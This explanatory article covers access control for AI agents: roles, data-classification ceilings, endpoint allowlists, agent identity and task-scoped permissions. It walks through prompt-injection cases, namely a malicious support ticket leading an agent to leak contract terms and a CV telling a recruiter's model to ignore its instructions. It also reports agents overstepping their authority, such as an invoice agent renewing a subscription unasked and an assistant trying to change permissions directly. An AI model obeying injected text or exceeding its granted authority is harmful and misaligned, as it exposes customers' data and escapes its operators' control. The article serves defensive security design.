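# Limiting AI agents by role, data classification and permitted model endpoints

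## What the three limits are and why an agent needs them

Access control governs who may do what with which data. Organisations have long applied it to employees and ordinary programs, and they now also apply it to AI agents. An agent is software in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through tools, for instance by searching a database or sending a message. An organisation can give each agent an identity and attach three limits to it: a role, a maximum data classification and a list of the model endpoints that the agent may call.

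A company's support department might run a ticket agent that summarizes long customer exchanges, such as thirty messages about a wrong invoice, for the employee who has to reply. The agent reaches its language model at an address called the summary endpoint. The company's sales and legal staff use the contract endpoint, which drafts contracts from past deals. Summarizing a ticket never requires a contract, so the company bars the ticket agent from the contract endpoint.

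The company sorts its data into four classifications: Public (0), Internal (1), Confidential (2) and Restricted (3). Tickets hold customers' names and account details, which can make them Confidential. The terms of past deals are Restricted. The summary endpoint may receive data up to Confidential, and its output is no more sensitive than its input. The contract endpoint may receive data up to Restricted, and because its drafts can repeat terms from old deals, the company treats them as Restricted too. The ticket agent's limits then look like this:

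| Limit | Question | Value for the ticket agent |
|---|---|---|
| Role | What may it do? | Ticket summarizer |
| Classification ceiling | How sensitive may the data be? | Confidential (2) |
| Endpoint allowlist | Which models may it call? | The summary endpoint only |

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, supplies its context and executes its tool calls. For example, when the model outputs a request to open a ticket, the harness opens the ticket and places the contents in the next prompt. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent. Isolation depends on the environment in which the harness runs and on the controls around it.

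A model endpoint is a network address that accepts a prompt and returns a model's output. The term also covers the instructions, documents and tools behind that address. Two endpoints can therefore run the same model but carry very different risks. The contract endpoint is sensitive because it draws on old deals, whichever model writes the draft.

The limits apply to a principal, which is a human or software identity that an organisation grants permissions to. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, described the principal as the unit of accountability. OpenAI recommends treating an agent as a non-human principal, separate from the employees it works for.

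### Least privilege

The case for narrow limits is older than agents. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every program and user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or an error. They also noted that when fewer programs hold a privilege, an auditor investigating its misuse has fewer programs to examine. If a competitor obtains the terms of a Restricted deal, for example, investigators can rule out the ticket agent if it never had access to those terms.

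The allowlist follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which bases access on permission rather than exclusion, so anything nobody has considered stays closed. If the company instead kept a list of forbidden endpoints that included the contract endpoint, a second contract-drafting service launched next spring under a new name would be open to the ticket agent from its first day. Under an allowlist, the new service stays closed until somebody adds it. Wrong refusals are also easier to notice than wrong permissions, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted, because a wrong refusal stops legitimate work and someone complains, while a wrong permission can go unnoticed for years.

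Complete mediation requires the system to check every access for authority, and designers to distrust shortcuts that reuse an earlier result. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in four other countries, includes a scenario similar to that of the ticket agent. In this scenario, an agent that triages support tickets relies on authorization decisions cached at start-up. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, and the agent can use the stale approvals to invoke account-management functions that should have needed a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

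Agents need such limits even when nobody attacks them. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep flowing. The renewal is a new contract that no one asked the agent to make, even if the vendor is approved and the amount is within bounds. Conventional software would have stopped because the case fell outside its rules, and an employee would probably have asked a manager.

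### Where the limits come from

In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role and then assigns people or programs to it. When a payroll clerk changes jobs, the administrator changes one assignment instead of the permissions on hundreds of files. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed it as an alternative to discretionary access control, in which a file's creator can change who else may use it. They thought many businesses and civilian agencies had no good reason to rely on discretionary control. The ticket agent's role follows their model with little change.

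The classification ceiling comes from mandatory access control, in which a central authority, rather than a file's creator, decides who can access the file. The authority labels data by sensitivity and clears each user up to some level, and the system compares the label with the clearance. Lattice models of classification define this comparison exactly. Ferraiolo and Kuhn considered mandatory access control suited to military systems that hold several levels of secrets at once. Saltzer and Schroeder mention an early system, ADEPT, that tracked the classification of all the data going into a file and gave the output the highest level among them.

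Attribute-based access control is more general. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a method that decides each request from attributes of the requester and the thing requested, conditions such as the time of day, and policies that refer to all of these. Roles and clearances are both attributes, so an attribute-based system can also enforce role-based and mandatory rules. The endpoint allowlist fits this model best because the list is an attribute of the agent, and the policy checks whether the endpoint's name is on it. The allowlist also resembles an access control list, which names the principals that may use an object, except that the allowlist belongs to the agent and names the objects it may use.

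The attribute-based form also lets one rule combine the three limits and permit a request only if it passes all of them. A company using roles alone would need forty roles to cover ten jobs at four possible data ceilings, and more to cover different endpoints. Hu and colleagues call this problem "role explosion".

### One malicious ticket

Suppose a customer negotiating a renewal opens a ticket about a late delivery. The customer adds a paragraph at the bottom saying the summary must include a draft renewal contract on the best terms the company has given anyone this year. Suppose also that customers can see the summaries of their own tickets, and that the company has not yet set any limits, so the agent's credentials work at every endpoint.

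The harness puts the ticket in the prompt, including its last paragraph. The model treats that paragraph as part of its task and outputs a call to the contract endpoint. The harness executes the call with the agent's valid credentials, and the endpoint returns a draft built from other customers' deals. The draft goes into the summary, which the customer reads.

This is prompt injection, where the agent's model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction to follow. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. A job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate.

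The damage in the ticket case also depends on an older fault, the confused deputy, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, at a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write to its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there, and the billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing information. The compiler was acting with both its own authority and the user's, and had no way to keep the two separate.

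Hardy adds that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. The ticket agent likewise posed no danger to the company's deals until its credentials gave it access to the contract endpoint.

Hardy's remedy was to make the program use a specific grant of authority for each file, so that the user's request would carry only the user's rights. That works for a compiler because its programmers know which part of the code serves whom. David C doubts that any such repair exists for a language model, which he describes as "inherently confusable". The practical alternative is to limit what a confused deputy can do. With the three limits in force, the customer's paragraph may still fool the model into outputting the call, but the call fails because the contract endpoint is not on the allowlist, drafting contracts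 is not in the role, and a Restricted answer would exceed the Confidential ceiling.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a boundary

A line in the agent's instructions that reads "never draft contracts" does not guarantee that the agent won't draft one, because the model receives that line and the customer's paragraph as text in the same prompt. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop that attack with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the typed text as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can make an attack harder by training the model to give priority to its instructions or by marking the ticket as data. Filtering for known phrases helps less, since an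 attacker can reword the request endlessly.

An agent therefore follows an instruction of this kind only with some probability. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about training a model never to do something, and gives the example of a hypothetical guard that correctly refuses 99% of the time. At that rate, if each malicious ticket has an independent 1% chance of success, a customer who sends a hundred of them has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. Assuming independence understates the risk, because a real attacker learns from the refusals.

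The instruction can also fail without an attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" but says they can improve an agent's judgement. The line is still worth keeping in the prompt, if only because it should reduce the number of forbidden calls the agent attempts.

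An enforced boundary sits outside the model. The company can require the agent's calls to models and tools to pass through a gateway, a service that can refuse them. The gateway checks whether the requested endpoint's name is on the agent's allowlist. It doesn't consider the customer's wording, so a more persuasive ticket can't get an unlisted endpoint approved. The allowlist can still be wrong, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre counts incomplete or outdated allowlists among the common configuration risks. But an administrator can find such errors by reading the list, which is much easier than predicting how a model will respond to every possible ticket.

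### What the agent can reach and what harm remains

OpenAI distinguishes an agent's reachable surface from its effective blast radius. The reachable surface covers everything open to the agent: which systems and data it can get into, what it can do there and where it can send the results. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible once the controls are in force. A third term, the maximum completed effect, refers to the most consequential thing the agent can finish before a person or another system has to make a decision.

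OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. The agent has broad reach because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. A company using the agent might require an employee to approve each message before it is sent, but the sensitive records the agent has already read can still leak through another permitted path. OpenAI advises limiting both the data an agent receives and the effects it can have.

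The ticket agent shows how the limits differ from an approval step. With an enforced allowlist, the agent cannot reach the contract endpoint, so no tired employee has to spot stolen deal terms in a draft. The ceiling likewise blocks the agent's access to Restricted data in general.

An agent that stays within all three limits can still do a good deal of harm. An attacker can write a ticket that induces a false summary, for example that an employee promised a full refund. If the agent can open other customers' tickets, the attacker can also request a detail from one of them. The limits allow both requests because each uses an operation within the role, data within the ceiling and the one permitted endpoint. David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing.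 The ticket agent could then open only the tickets of the customer whose complaint it was reading, which would protect other customers' details but wouldn't prevent the false summary.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A ticket agent allowed to handle data classified up to Confidential arguably goes against that advice. A company that runs one anyway accepts the risk of whatever harm the agent can still do within its limits.

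## Giving the agent its own identity and attaching the limits to it

A ceiling or an allowlist has no effect until the company's systems can identify which agent is calling. The text of a request to the contract endpoint doesn't prove where the request came from. The company therefore has to record the agent's limits under a name and give the running software a way to prove that the name is its own.

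Some companies let an agent log in as the employee who launched it instead of giving it its own identity. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules that out because the agent inherits all of the employee's access and nobody can tell their actions apart afterwards. The setup he recommends depends on whether the agent does a job for the business or a task for one person. A ticket-triage agent works across every customer's tickets and belongs to no single employee, so he would run it under its own identity alone, with permission to read the queue and to change only routing and labels. An agent that makes changes to servers for an engineer would also have its own identity, but each request would include the engineer's identity as well.

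### Writing the record

Registration starts with an identifier. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), requires each agent to have exactly one unique identifier, which stays the same for as long as the identity exists, so log entries made months apart point to the same agent. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal for platforms that host many agents per customer, also forbids reassigning an identifier, because a new agent could otherwise inherit permissions that somebody forgot to delete when the old one was retired.

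The record also needs to name a responsible person. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, splits that job between an owner, who handles technical operation and incidents, and a sponsor, who answers for business decisions such as whether the company still needs the agent. The head of support, for example, can judge whether the summaries are useful but probably can't repair the agent at night. A one-line statement of purpose helps later reviewers. If someone asks next year to add the contract endpoint, reviewers can see that it has nothing to do with summarizing tickets.

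With the three limits added, the ticket agent's record might look like this:

```
agent:      support/ticket-agent
purpose:    summarize support tickets for the employee who replies
owner:      lead engineer, support tools
sponsor:    head of support
role:       ticket-summarizer
ceiling:    2            # Confidential
endpoints:  [summary]    # all others refused
status:     active
version:    7
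```

Kasselman and colleagues leave the format of such policies open but want them versioned and reviewable. The version number lets an investigator find out which limits applied on a given day. The record contains no secret, so a leaked copy does little damage. But anyone who can edit the record can raise the ceiling by changing the 2 to a 3, so neither the agent nor its harness should have permission to edit it.

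### Connecting the record to the running software

When the ticket agent starts, an issuing service checks evidence about it, such as which machine it runs on and whether its software is intact. If the evidence is acceptable, the service issues a credential that ties the agent's identifier to a cryptographic key. Kasselman and colleagues call this check "posture assessment" and would repeat it at every renewal. If someone tampers with the harness after it receives a credential, it may then fail to get the next one.

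The harness holds the credential and must never pass it to the language model. If a ticket contains an instruction to print it, the model can't comply, because the credential was never in the prompt.

The harness typically needs to attach an access token to each call. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting limited access, the agent proves its identity to an authorization server, which issues a token that identifies the agent, the service the token is for and the expiry time. The receiving service, or a gateway in front of it, verifies the token, finds the agent's limits and checks the request against them. If the agent is working for a particular employee, a token exchange can add that employee's identity.

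An investigator may need more than the agent's name. OpenAI treats identity as a combination of a bill of materials for the agent's software, a runtime identity for the running process, an identifier for the task, and often client and session identifiers. Suppose the company runs twenty copies of the ticket agent and one begins to invent refunds. All twenty share a record, so investigators use the runtime identity to find the faulty copy. The bill of materials may show that it received a different library last night, and the task identifiers show which tickets it has handled since.

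### How shared credentials defeat the limits

Suppose the ticket agent and the sales department's contract assistant call their models with the same API key, a fixed string that a service accepts as proof of permission. The contract endpoint has to accept the key, because the contract assistant needs it, and so it also accepts the key from the ticket agent. Whatever the two records say, each agent can now do anything that either may do:

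- allowlist: {summary} ∪ {contract} = {summary, contract}
- ceiling: max(2, 3) = 3, or Restricted

The company can't fix this by narrowing the key's permissions, since that would break the contract assistant. It also can't cancel the key for just one agent. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns that a leaked shared key exposes every agent that holds it until the company replaces each copy. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, because the keys are hard to replace and don't identify who is using them.

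A reused service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, causes the same trouble and also makes actions harder to trace. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test in which an assistant was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was tomorrow, the assistant tried to change the permissions directly. If the assistant had been using a shared administrator account, the change could have gone through and looked legitimate. The log would have shown the account, but not who wanted the access or whether anyone had approved it.

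A proxy can hold the key and add it to the agent's requests on their way out, which keeps the key away from the agent but doesn't restore the limits by itself. Thakker points out that a proxy which adds credentials to any request is another confused deputy, and that one shared credential behind it makes all the agents look identical in the logs. The proxy has to identify each agent and apply that agent's own limits.

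### Credentials that expire and credentials tied to a key

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. A short lifetime limits the damage from theft, because a thief who steals a 60-minute token can use it for an hour at most. Kolhe (2026), in *Identity and Authorization*, cites the Salesloft Drift breach, which compromised more than 700 organisations and in which OAuth tokens had stayed active for months after the workflows that used them had ended. A short lifetime only helps if the thief can't get another token, so Thakker advises checking whether a refresh token, which an agent can exchange for new access tokens, is stored in the same place.

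The company can also make a stolen token useless by tying it to a key. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) does this in four steps:

1. The ticket agent's harness creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key.
2. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the access token.
3. For each request, the harness uses the private key to sign a small proof. The proof contains the request's method (such as GET or POST), the address without its query string, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
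4. The receiving service checks the signature, and checks that the public key matches the fingerprint in the token.

With DPoP, someone who finds the token in a log file can't produce the signature needed to use it. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends DPoP to mitigate many token thefts.

The proof doesn't cover the request's body, query string or most headers. When the ticket agent calls the summary endpoint, the ticket text travels in the body. An attacker who controls a machine along the way, where one encrypted connection ends and another begins, could replace that text without invalidating the proof. The attacker could also capture an unused proof and its token, then send them with a different prompt while the proof is still recent enough. Services can reject reused proofs by checking their unique numbers, but that doesn't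 help if the attacker's copy arrives first.

HTTP Message Signatures can close this gap. Kasselman and colleagues describe a profile that requires the sender to sign a digest of the content as well, so any change to the ticket text would invalidate the signature. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates when they open an encrypted connection. This protects everything sent over that connection, but only until a proxy or load balancer terminates it and opens another.

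None of these methods helps against an attacker who has copied the private key, so Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping it in hardware-backed storage. They don't help against prompt injection either. If a malicious ticket causes the model to request another customer's details, the harness will still sign the request with a valid signature.

### Keeping the limits in the token or in a registry

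The company must decide where the receiving service gets the limits. The authorization server can copy the role, ceiling and allowlist into each token and sign the token. The summary endpoint then checks the signature and reads the limits without contacting another service, which is fast and works even if the registry of agent records is down. But the limits in a token can't change after the server signs it, and every service that receives the token can read them.

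Alternatively, the token can carry only the agent's identifier, and the service can look up the agent's current record in the registry at each request. OAuth introspection is similar, in that a service queries the authorization server to check whether a token is still active and what it permits. A lookup returns the current limits, but it makes every request depend on the registry. If the registry fails, the service must either refuse everything, which stops the agent, or permit everything, which removes the limits. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults supports refusal. This is tolerable for the ticket agent, since employees can read the tickets themselves for an hour.

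Suppose the ticket agent receives a 60-minute token at 10:00. At 10:20 the security team discovers that summaries have been exposing account details and lowers the ceiling from Confidential (2) to Internal (1). At 10:30 the agent requests a Confidential ticket. The rule permits access if the data's classification is no higher than the ceiling.

A service that reads the ceiling from the token compares the request's level of 2 with a ceiling of 2 and permits it, while a service that looks up the record finds a ceiling of 1 and refuses. If the agent opens a Confidential ticket every two minutes, the old token lets it open about twenty more between 10:20 and 11:00. Its next token will carry the lower ceiling, provided the authorization server reads the current record when it issues that token.

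The company can also choose something in between:

| Where the service finds the ceiling | Old ceiling can apply until | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 11:00 | No lookups during the hour |
| 5-minute tokens | 10:25 at the latest | Twelve times as many token requests |
| Registry, reusing answers for 60 seconds | 10:21 at the latest | Up to one lookup a minute |
| Registry, at every request | 10:20 | Every request depends on the registry |

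A system can also use the OpenID Shared Signals Framework to notify services that it has revoked a session or that an agent's risk has changed. Kasselman and colleagues require recipients to act on such notices without undue delay and to stop using cached decisions that are no longer valid. A notice may fail to arrive, so the token still needs a short lifetime.

For the ticket agent, looking up its limits at every request seems the better choice. A language model often takes seconds to write a summary, and a well-run registry can return the limits in milliseconds, so employees would hardly notice the delay. Tokens can still carry the agent's identity, which changes far less often than its limits.

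Even an immediate lookup doesn't remove what the agent has already read. A Confidential ticket that the harness loaded at 10:15 is still in the agent's context at 10:30. The security team therefore has to end the run as well as lower the ceiling. OpenAI similarly notes that in an emergency, stopping a task may not invalidate a token that another service already holds, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

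### What Microsoft, AWS and Google provide

The large cloud providers each supply parts of this arrangement. In Microsoft Entra, administrators can attach custom security attributes to an agent's identity, such as its department, its approval status or a sensitivity tier, which could hold the ticket agent's ceiling. Conditional Access policies can then use these attributes to decide which agents' token requests to block. For example, a policy could deny agents with a Confidential tier any token for the application that contains the contract endpoint. This keeps an agent out of a whole application, but the company still needs a separate check to compare the ceiling with each ticket.

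The sensitivity tier also has no effect until a policy uses it. Microsoft warns that Entra allows every token request from an agent by default, so a company using Entra has to write a policy that blocks any agent it hasn't approved. Disabling an agent stops it from getting new tokens, but its permissions and group memberships stay in the directory and take effect again without a fresh approval if someone re-enables it.

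AWS, Amazon's cloud service, recommends permission boundaries. In AWS, a "role" is an identity that software can take on, and a permission boundary sets the maximum permissions that identity can have. The agent gets only the permissions that appear in both its own policy and the boundary. This guards against what AWS describes as developers' habit of adding a permission each time they get an access-denied error. If a developer gives the ticket agent access to the deals database this way, the boundary still blocks it. Because a boundary specifies actions and resources, the company has to translate the label "Confidential" into particular storage locations or tags.

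AWS's guidance has five levels of maturity. Shared API keys belong to the first level, and boundaries on every agent role appear only at the fourth. AWS also advises against reviewing agents' access yearly, as is common for employees, because agents gain tools and permissions much faster.

Google ties identity most closely to a key. According to Google Cloud's *IAM policies overview*, each agent identity comes with a certificate and a token bound to that certificate. Agents must use mutual TLS to reach Google's Agent Gateway, and a Google-managed policy requires DPoP beyond the gateway. Google also comes closest to offering an endpoint allowlist. Administrators register endpoints and grant an agent access to individual ones, so granting access to only the summary endpoint would reproduce the ticket agent's list.

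Two settings could undo that. An administrator can grant access to an entire registry, which would include the contract endpoint if the company had registered it there. The gateway also has a dry-run mode for testing, which logs forbidden calls but lets them through, and a company could forget to turn on enforcement afterward.

### Where the standards stand

In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked for advice on a possible demonstration project. Its paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asked which metadata an agent's identity needs, whether that metadata should change with the task, and how organisations should issue and revoke agents' keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

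NIST used the responses in two blog posts. *Back to the Future* appeared in August, and Booth and three co-authors (2026) published ten design tenets in October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity with minimal, temporary and revocable access. They also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't yet satisfy every tenet.

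NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the comments on an online resource hub and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use for AI. NIST has not yet published the practice guide, which will include worked examples built in its laboratory.

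Respondents to a separate NIST request about agent security wanted much the same things. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and others as supporting unique credentials, narrow authorization and revocation at machine speed. Some of these companies sell identity and security products, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

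At the IETF, Kasselman and colleagues set out to combine existing standards instead of inventing new ones. One of them argues in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that the field has "an assembly gap" and no shortage of standards. In July 2026 they asked the IETF's working group on workload identity (a workload is a running piece of software) to adopt their draft. Minutes of the IETF meeting record several speakers in favour, two of them co-authors of the draft. One participant objected that it conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload. The group adopted the draft, and by 9 September it had been replaced by a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, which is still a working draft and not a standard.

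The doubt about workloads matters to companies that buy agents. Some products identify themselves with only a client name and a fixed secret. Even if a company writes a careful record for such an agent, anyone who copies the secret can act under that record.

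## Defining the role by the task

The ticket agent's record gives its role as `ticket-summarizer`, but the role grants no permissions until someone lists the operations it covers. Copying the permissions of the support employees the agent works for would let it close tickets, issue refunds and email customers, none of which it needs to do to summarize tickets, though copying is a quick way to fill the list. In July 2026 Microsoft advised companies to design agents' roles around discrete tasks, "not teams or org charts", with each role covering the smallest meaningful unit of work. Its examples include summarizing labeled documents and creating a draft ticket.

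### From the task to a list of operations

The company can start from runs that went well. It gives the agent a batch of old tickets in a test system, logs every operation, keeps the ones that a good summary needed and removes the rest. Three remain:

| Operation | What the role permits | What a looser version would add |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The ticket assigned to the agent | Every other customer's tickets |
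| Call a model | A request for a summary | Requests for other work, such as drafting |
| Save | The summary field of the same ticket | Changes to the ticket's status or messages |

The role does not permit the agent to delete anything or send email outside the company. The employee who reads the summary writes the reply, so the agent never needs to contact a customer.

A ticket system may offer a single permission that covers both reading and editing a ticket. The company should split it if it can, because an agent that can only read may still leak data but can't destroy the record an employee would use to notice the mistake. Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for gathering evidence and for acting on it, and an extra approval before an agent deletes data, exports it or changes anyone's privileges. The ticket agent can't be read-only because it has to save its summary, but the company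 can limit its writing to one field.

Logs show what the agent used, which may be more than it needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have sufficed. A role copied from such logs would include the privileges the agent didn't need.

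A stricter method is to remove permissions and see whether the agent can still do the task. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to coding agents, which read files of project rules that an attacker may have altered to request extra access. The system removes one permission at a time and runs the same task with and without it. If both results pass the tests, the system marks the permission as unnecessary for that task. The company could likewise withdraw the ticket agent's access to attachments, rerun fifty old tickets and compare the summaries. The result would only cover the tested cases. If none of the fifty tickets depended on a screenshot, access to attachments would look unnecessary even if later tickets required it.

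### Reach and authority

A correct list of operations can still permit too much if it describes them too broadly. OpenAI's invoice agent had legitimate access to the payment system when it tried to renew a subscription, but permission for each part of a payment doesn't include permission for the resulting business commitment. Whether the agent may renew a subscription depends on whether renewal is part of the task it received.

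The person who designs the role can build the approval requirement into the operation. The operation "make a payment" would let an agent pay for a renewal that nobody has ordered. Limiting it to "pay an invoice that matches an approved purchase order" prevents this, because the renewal has no purchase order to match. The harness can then pass the renewal to an employee. OpenAI recommends combining authority limited to the task with independent approval for new commitments.

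Software for building agents often leaves this work to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several common frameworks and found that they let a developer choose which tools a model can use but don't, by default, check whether each call is authorized. A developer who gives the ticket agent an `update_ticket` tool still has to write the check that limits it to one field of one ticket.

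### Why the ceiling and the allowlist stay out of the role

The company could combine all three limits into one role with a name like `ticket-summarizer-confidential-summary-only`. With 12 tasks, 4 possible data classification ceilings and 5 sets of endpoints, it would need 12 × 4 × 5 = 240 roles to cover every combination. If it stored the limits as separate attributes, it would need only 12 + 4 + 5 = 21 values.

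The company would never use all 240 roles, because some combinations, such as a contract drafter limited to Public data, have no use. The separate scheme helps more when something changes. A fifth data classification would add one value to the separate scheme but up to 60 roles to the combined one. If the company replaced the summary endpoint, the separate scheme would require it to edit only the endpoint set that contains just that endpoint, while the combined scheme would require it to edit up to 48 roles.

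Different people also have reasons to change different limits. The head of support knows what summarizing a ticket involves, while the security team decides how sensitive the data may be. When the security team lowered the ticket agent's ceiling at 10:20 in the earlier example, it changed one number. With combined roles, it would have had to find or create another role during the incident.

Separate attributes let an administrator combine values that nobody has considered together. For example, a ticket summarizer with a Restricted ceiling is a valid record but probably a mistake. Reviewers therefore need to read the whole record when any part of it changes.

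### Narrowing the role for a single task

Even a well-designed role grants more access than any single run needs. Over a week the ticket agent may need to read hundreds of tickets, but while it summarizes ticket 4127 it needs only that one. Companies have traditionally accepted this excess access because, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains, nobody could rewrite an employee's permissions for every piece of work. An agent's task, however, arrives as text that software can process, so a system can compute the permissions when it assigns the task.

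OpenFGA, an authorization system, supports this by treating the task itself as a principal. Agents start with no permissions. When the support queue assigns ticket 4127, the company's software could write two grants:

```
task:4127   can_read            ticket:4127
task:4127   can_save_summary    ticket:4127
```

For each request, the system can check that the task holds the permission and that the calling agent is assigned to the task. The second check prevents another agent from using the grant by naming the task. A grant can expire after ten minutes or after one use, and the software deletes any remaining grants when the task ends. OpenFGA can also extend a grant to a whole session or to all of an agent's future tasks, which is convenient but recreates a standing permission.

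OpenFGA enforces the grants but doesn't work out which ones a task needs. That is easy for the ticket agent, whose tasks all have the same shape, and much harder for a general assistant. In *MiniScope* (2025), Zhu, Tseng and colleagues calculate the answer for assistants that use people's email, calendars and files. Services such as Gmail already group their operations, or methods, into OAuth scopes. The agent submits a plan, and a solver selects scopes that cover every call in it at the lowest total cost:

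minimize Σ cost(v) · x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight of a scope is the number of methods it permits.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more scopes than a plan needs. Suppose an agent plans to read a ticket and save a summary. The ticket system has a reporting scope with three methods, including reading a ticket, and a support scope with four, including reading a ticket and saving a summary. Choosing call by call grants the reporting scope for reading, because it is narrower, and the support scope for saving, because no other scope permits it. Their method counts add up to 7, whereas the support scope alone covers the plan with 4. Overlaps like this are common. Zhu and colleagues found that 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods could be authorized by more than one route.

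They tested the solver on synthetic requests for ten real applications, where the solver and the permission checks together added 1–6% to running time. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, proprietary models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%. They also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more access than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods when it needed only 32. Its interface said it would only read email, but its permissions also allowed it to change and delete email.

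MiniScope doesn't stop an attack that stays inside a granted scope, such as one that opens a different message with the same method. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether several sets could tie for the lowest score. The choice between tied sets is arbitrary, and scoring by the number of methods gives deletion the same weight as listing.

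In *Progent* (2025), Shi, He and colleagues write rules about a call's arguments as well as the tool. A rule might permit messages only to Alice, for example, or reading only ticket 4127. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted, and proposes updates as the agent learns more. A solver then compares the new policy P′ with the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P permits, the update takes effect automatically only when

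A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. A malicious ticket might lead the model to propose access to the contract endpoint. The solver would still classify the proposal as an expansion, because it compares the two sets of permitted calls and ignores the reasons for the change.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated attacks. On AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in emails, files and similar data, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, they approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. The first policy, without any updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from setting the permissions before the agent read untrusted text. This approach suits agents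 like the ticket agent, whose needs the company knows in advance.

Only 6% of the updates needed approval, but that figure was probably low because the AgentDojo tests allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start. The main tests also used GPT-4o, an old model. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted more attacks than GPT-4o without Progent, and Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks against it from 6.8% to 0.5%.

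In March 2026, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warned that a malicious tool result could cause Progent's updates to relax its rules. The current version's solver detects such changes, but the approver must refuse them for the rules to hold. The paper also pointed out that Progent restricts only tool calls. Progent therefore wouldn't prevent the ticket agent from writing a false summary.

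A narrow permission can also last too long. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts one unit of exposure for every permission an agent holds at a step that doesn't need it. The ticket agent needs a different permission for each of its three steps, which are reading, calling a model and saving. If it holds all three permissions throughout, two are unnecessary at each step, for a total of 6. If it receives each permission at first use and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission also expires after its step, the total is 0.

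Across 12 constructed workflows, those three approaches averaged 26, 13 and 0, against 117 for an unrestricted agent. Yu and colleagues also ran a small language model on a mail task in which a fake delivery receipt asked for a second message to an outsider. The message went out in all nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. The experiment is small, and its expiring permissions relied on perfect knowledge of what each step required. The ticket agent's harness could come close to that knowledge, because the agent's steps rarely change order.

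### Agents that choose their own steps

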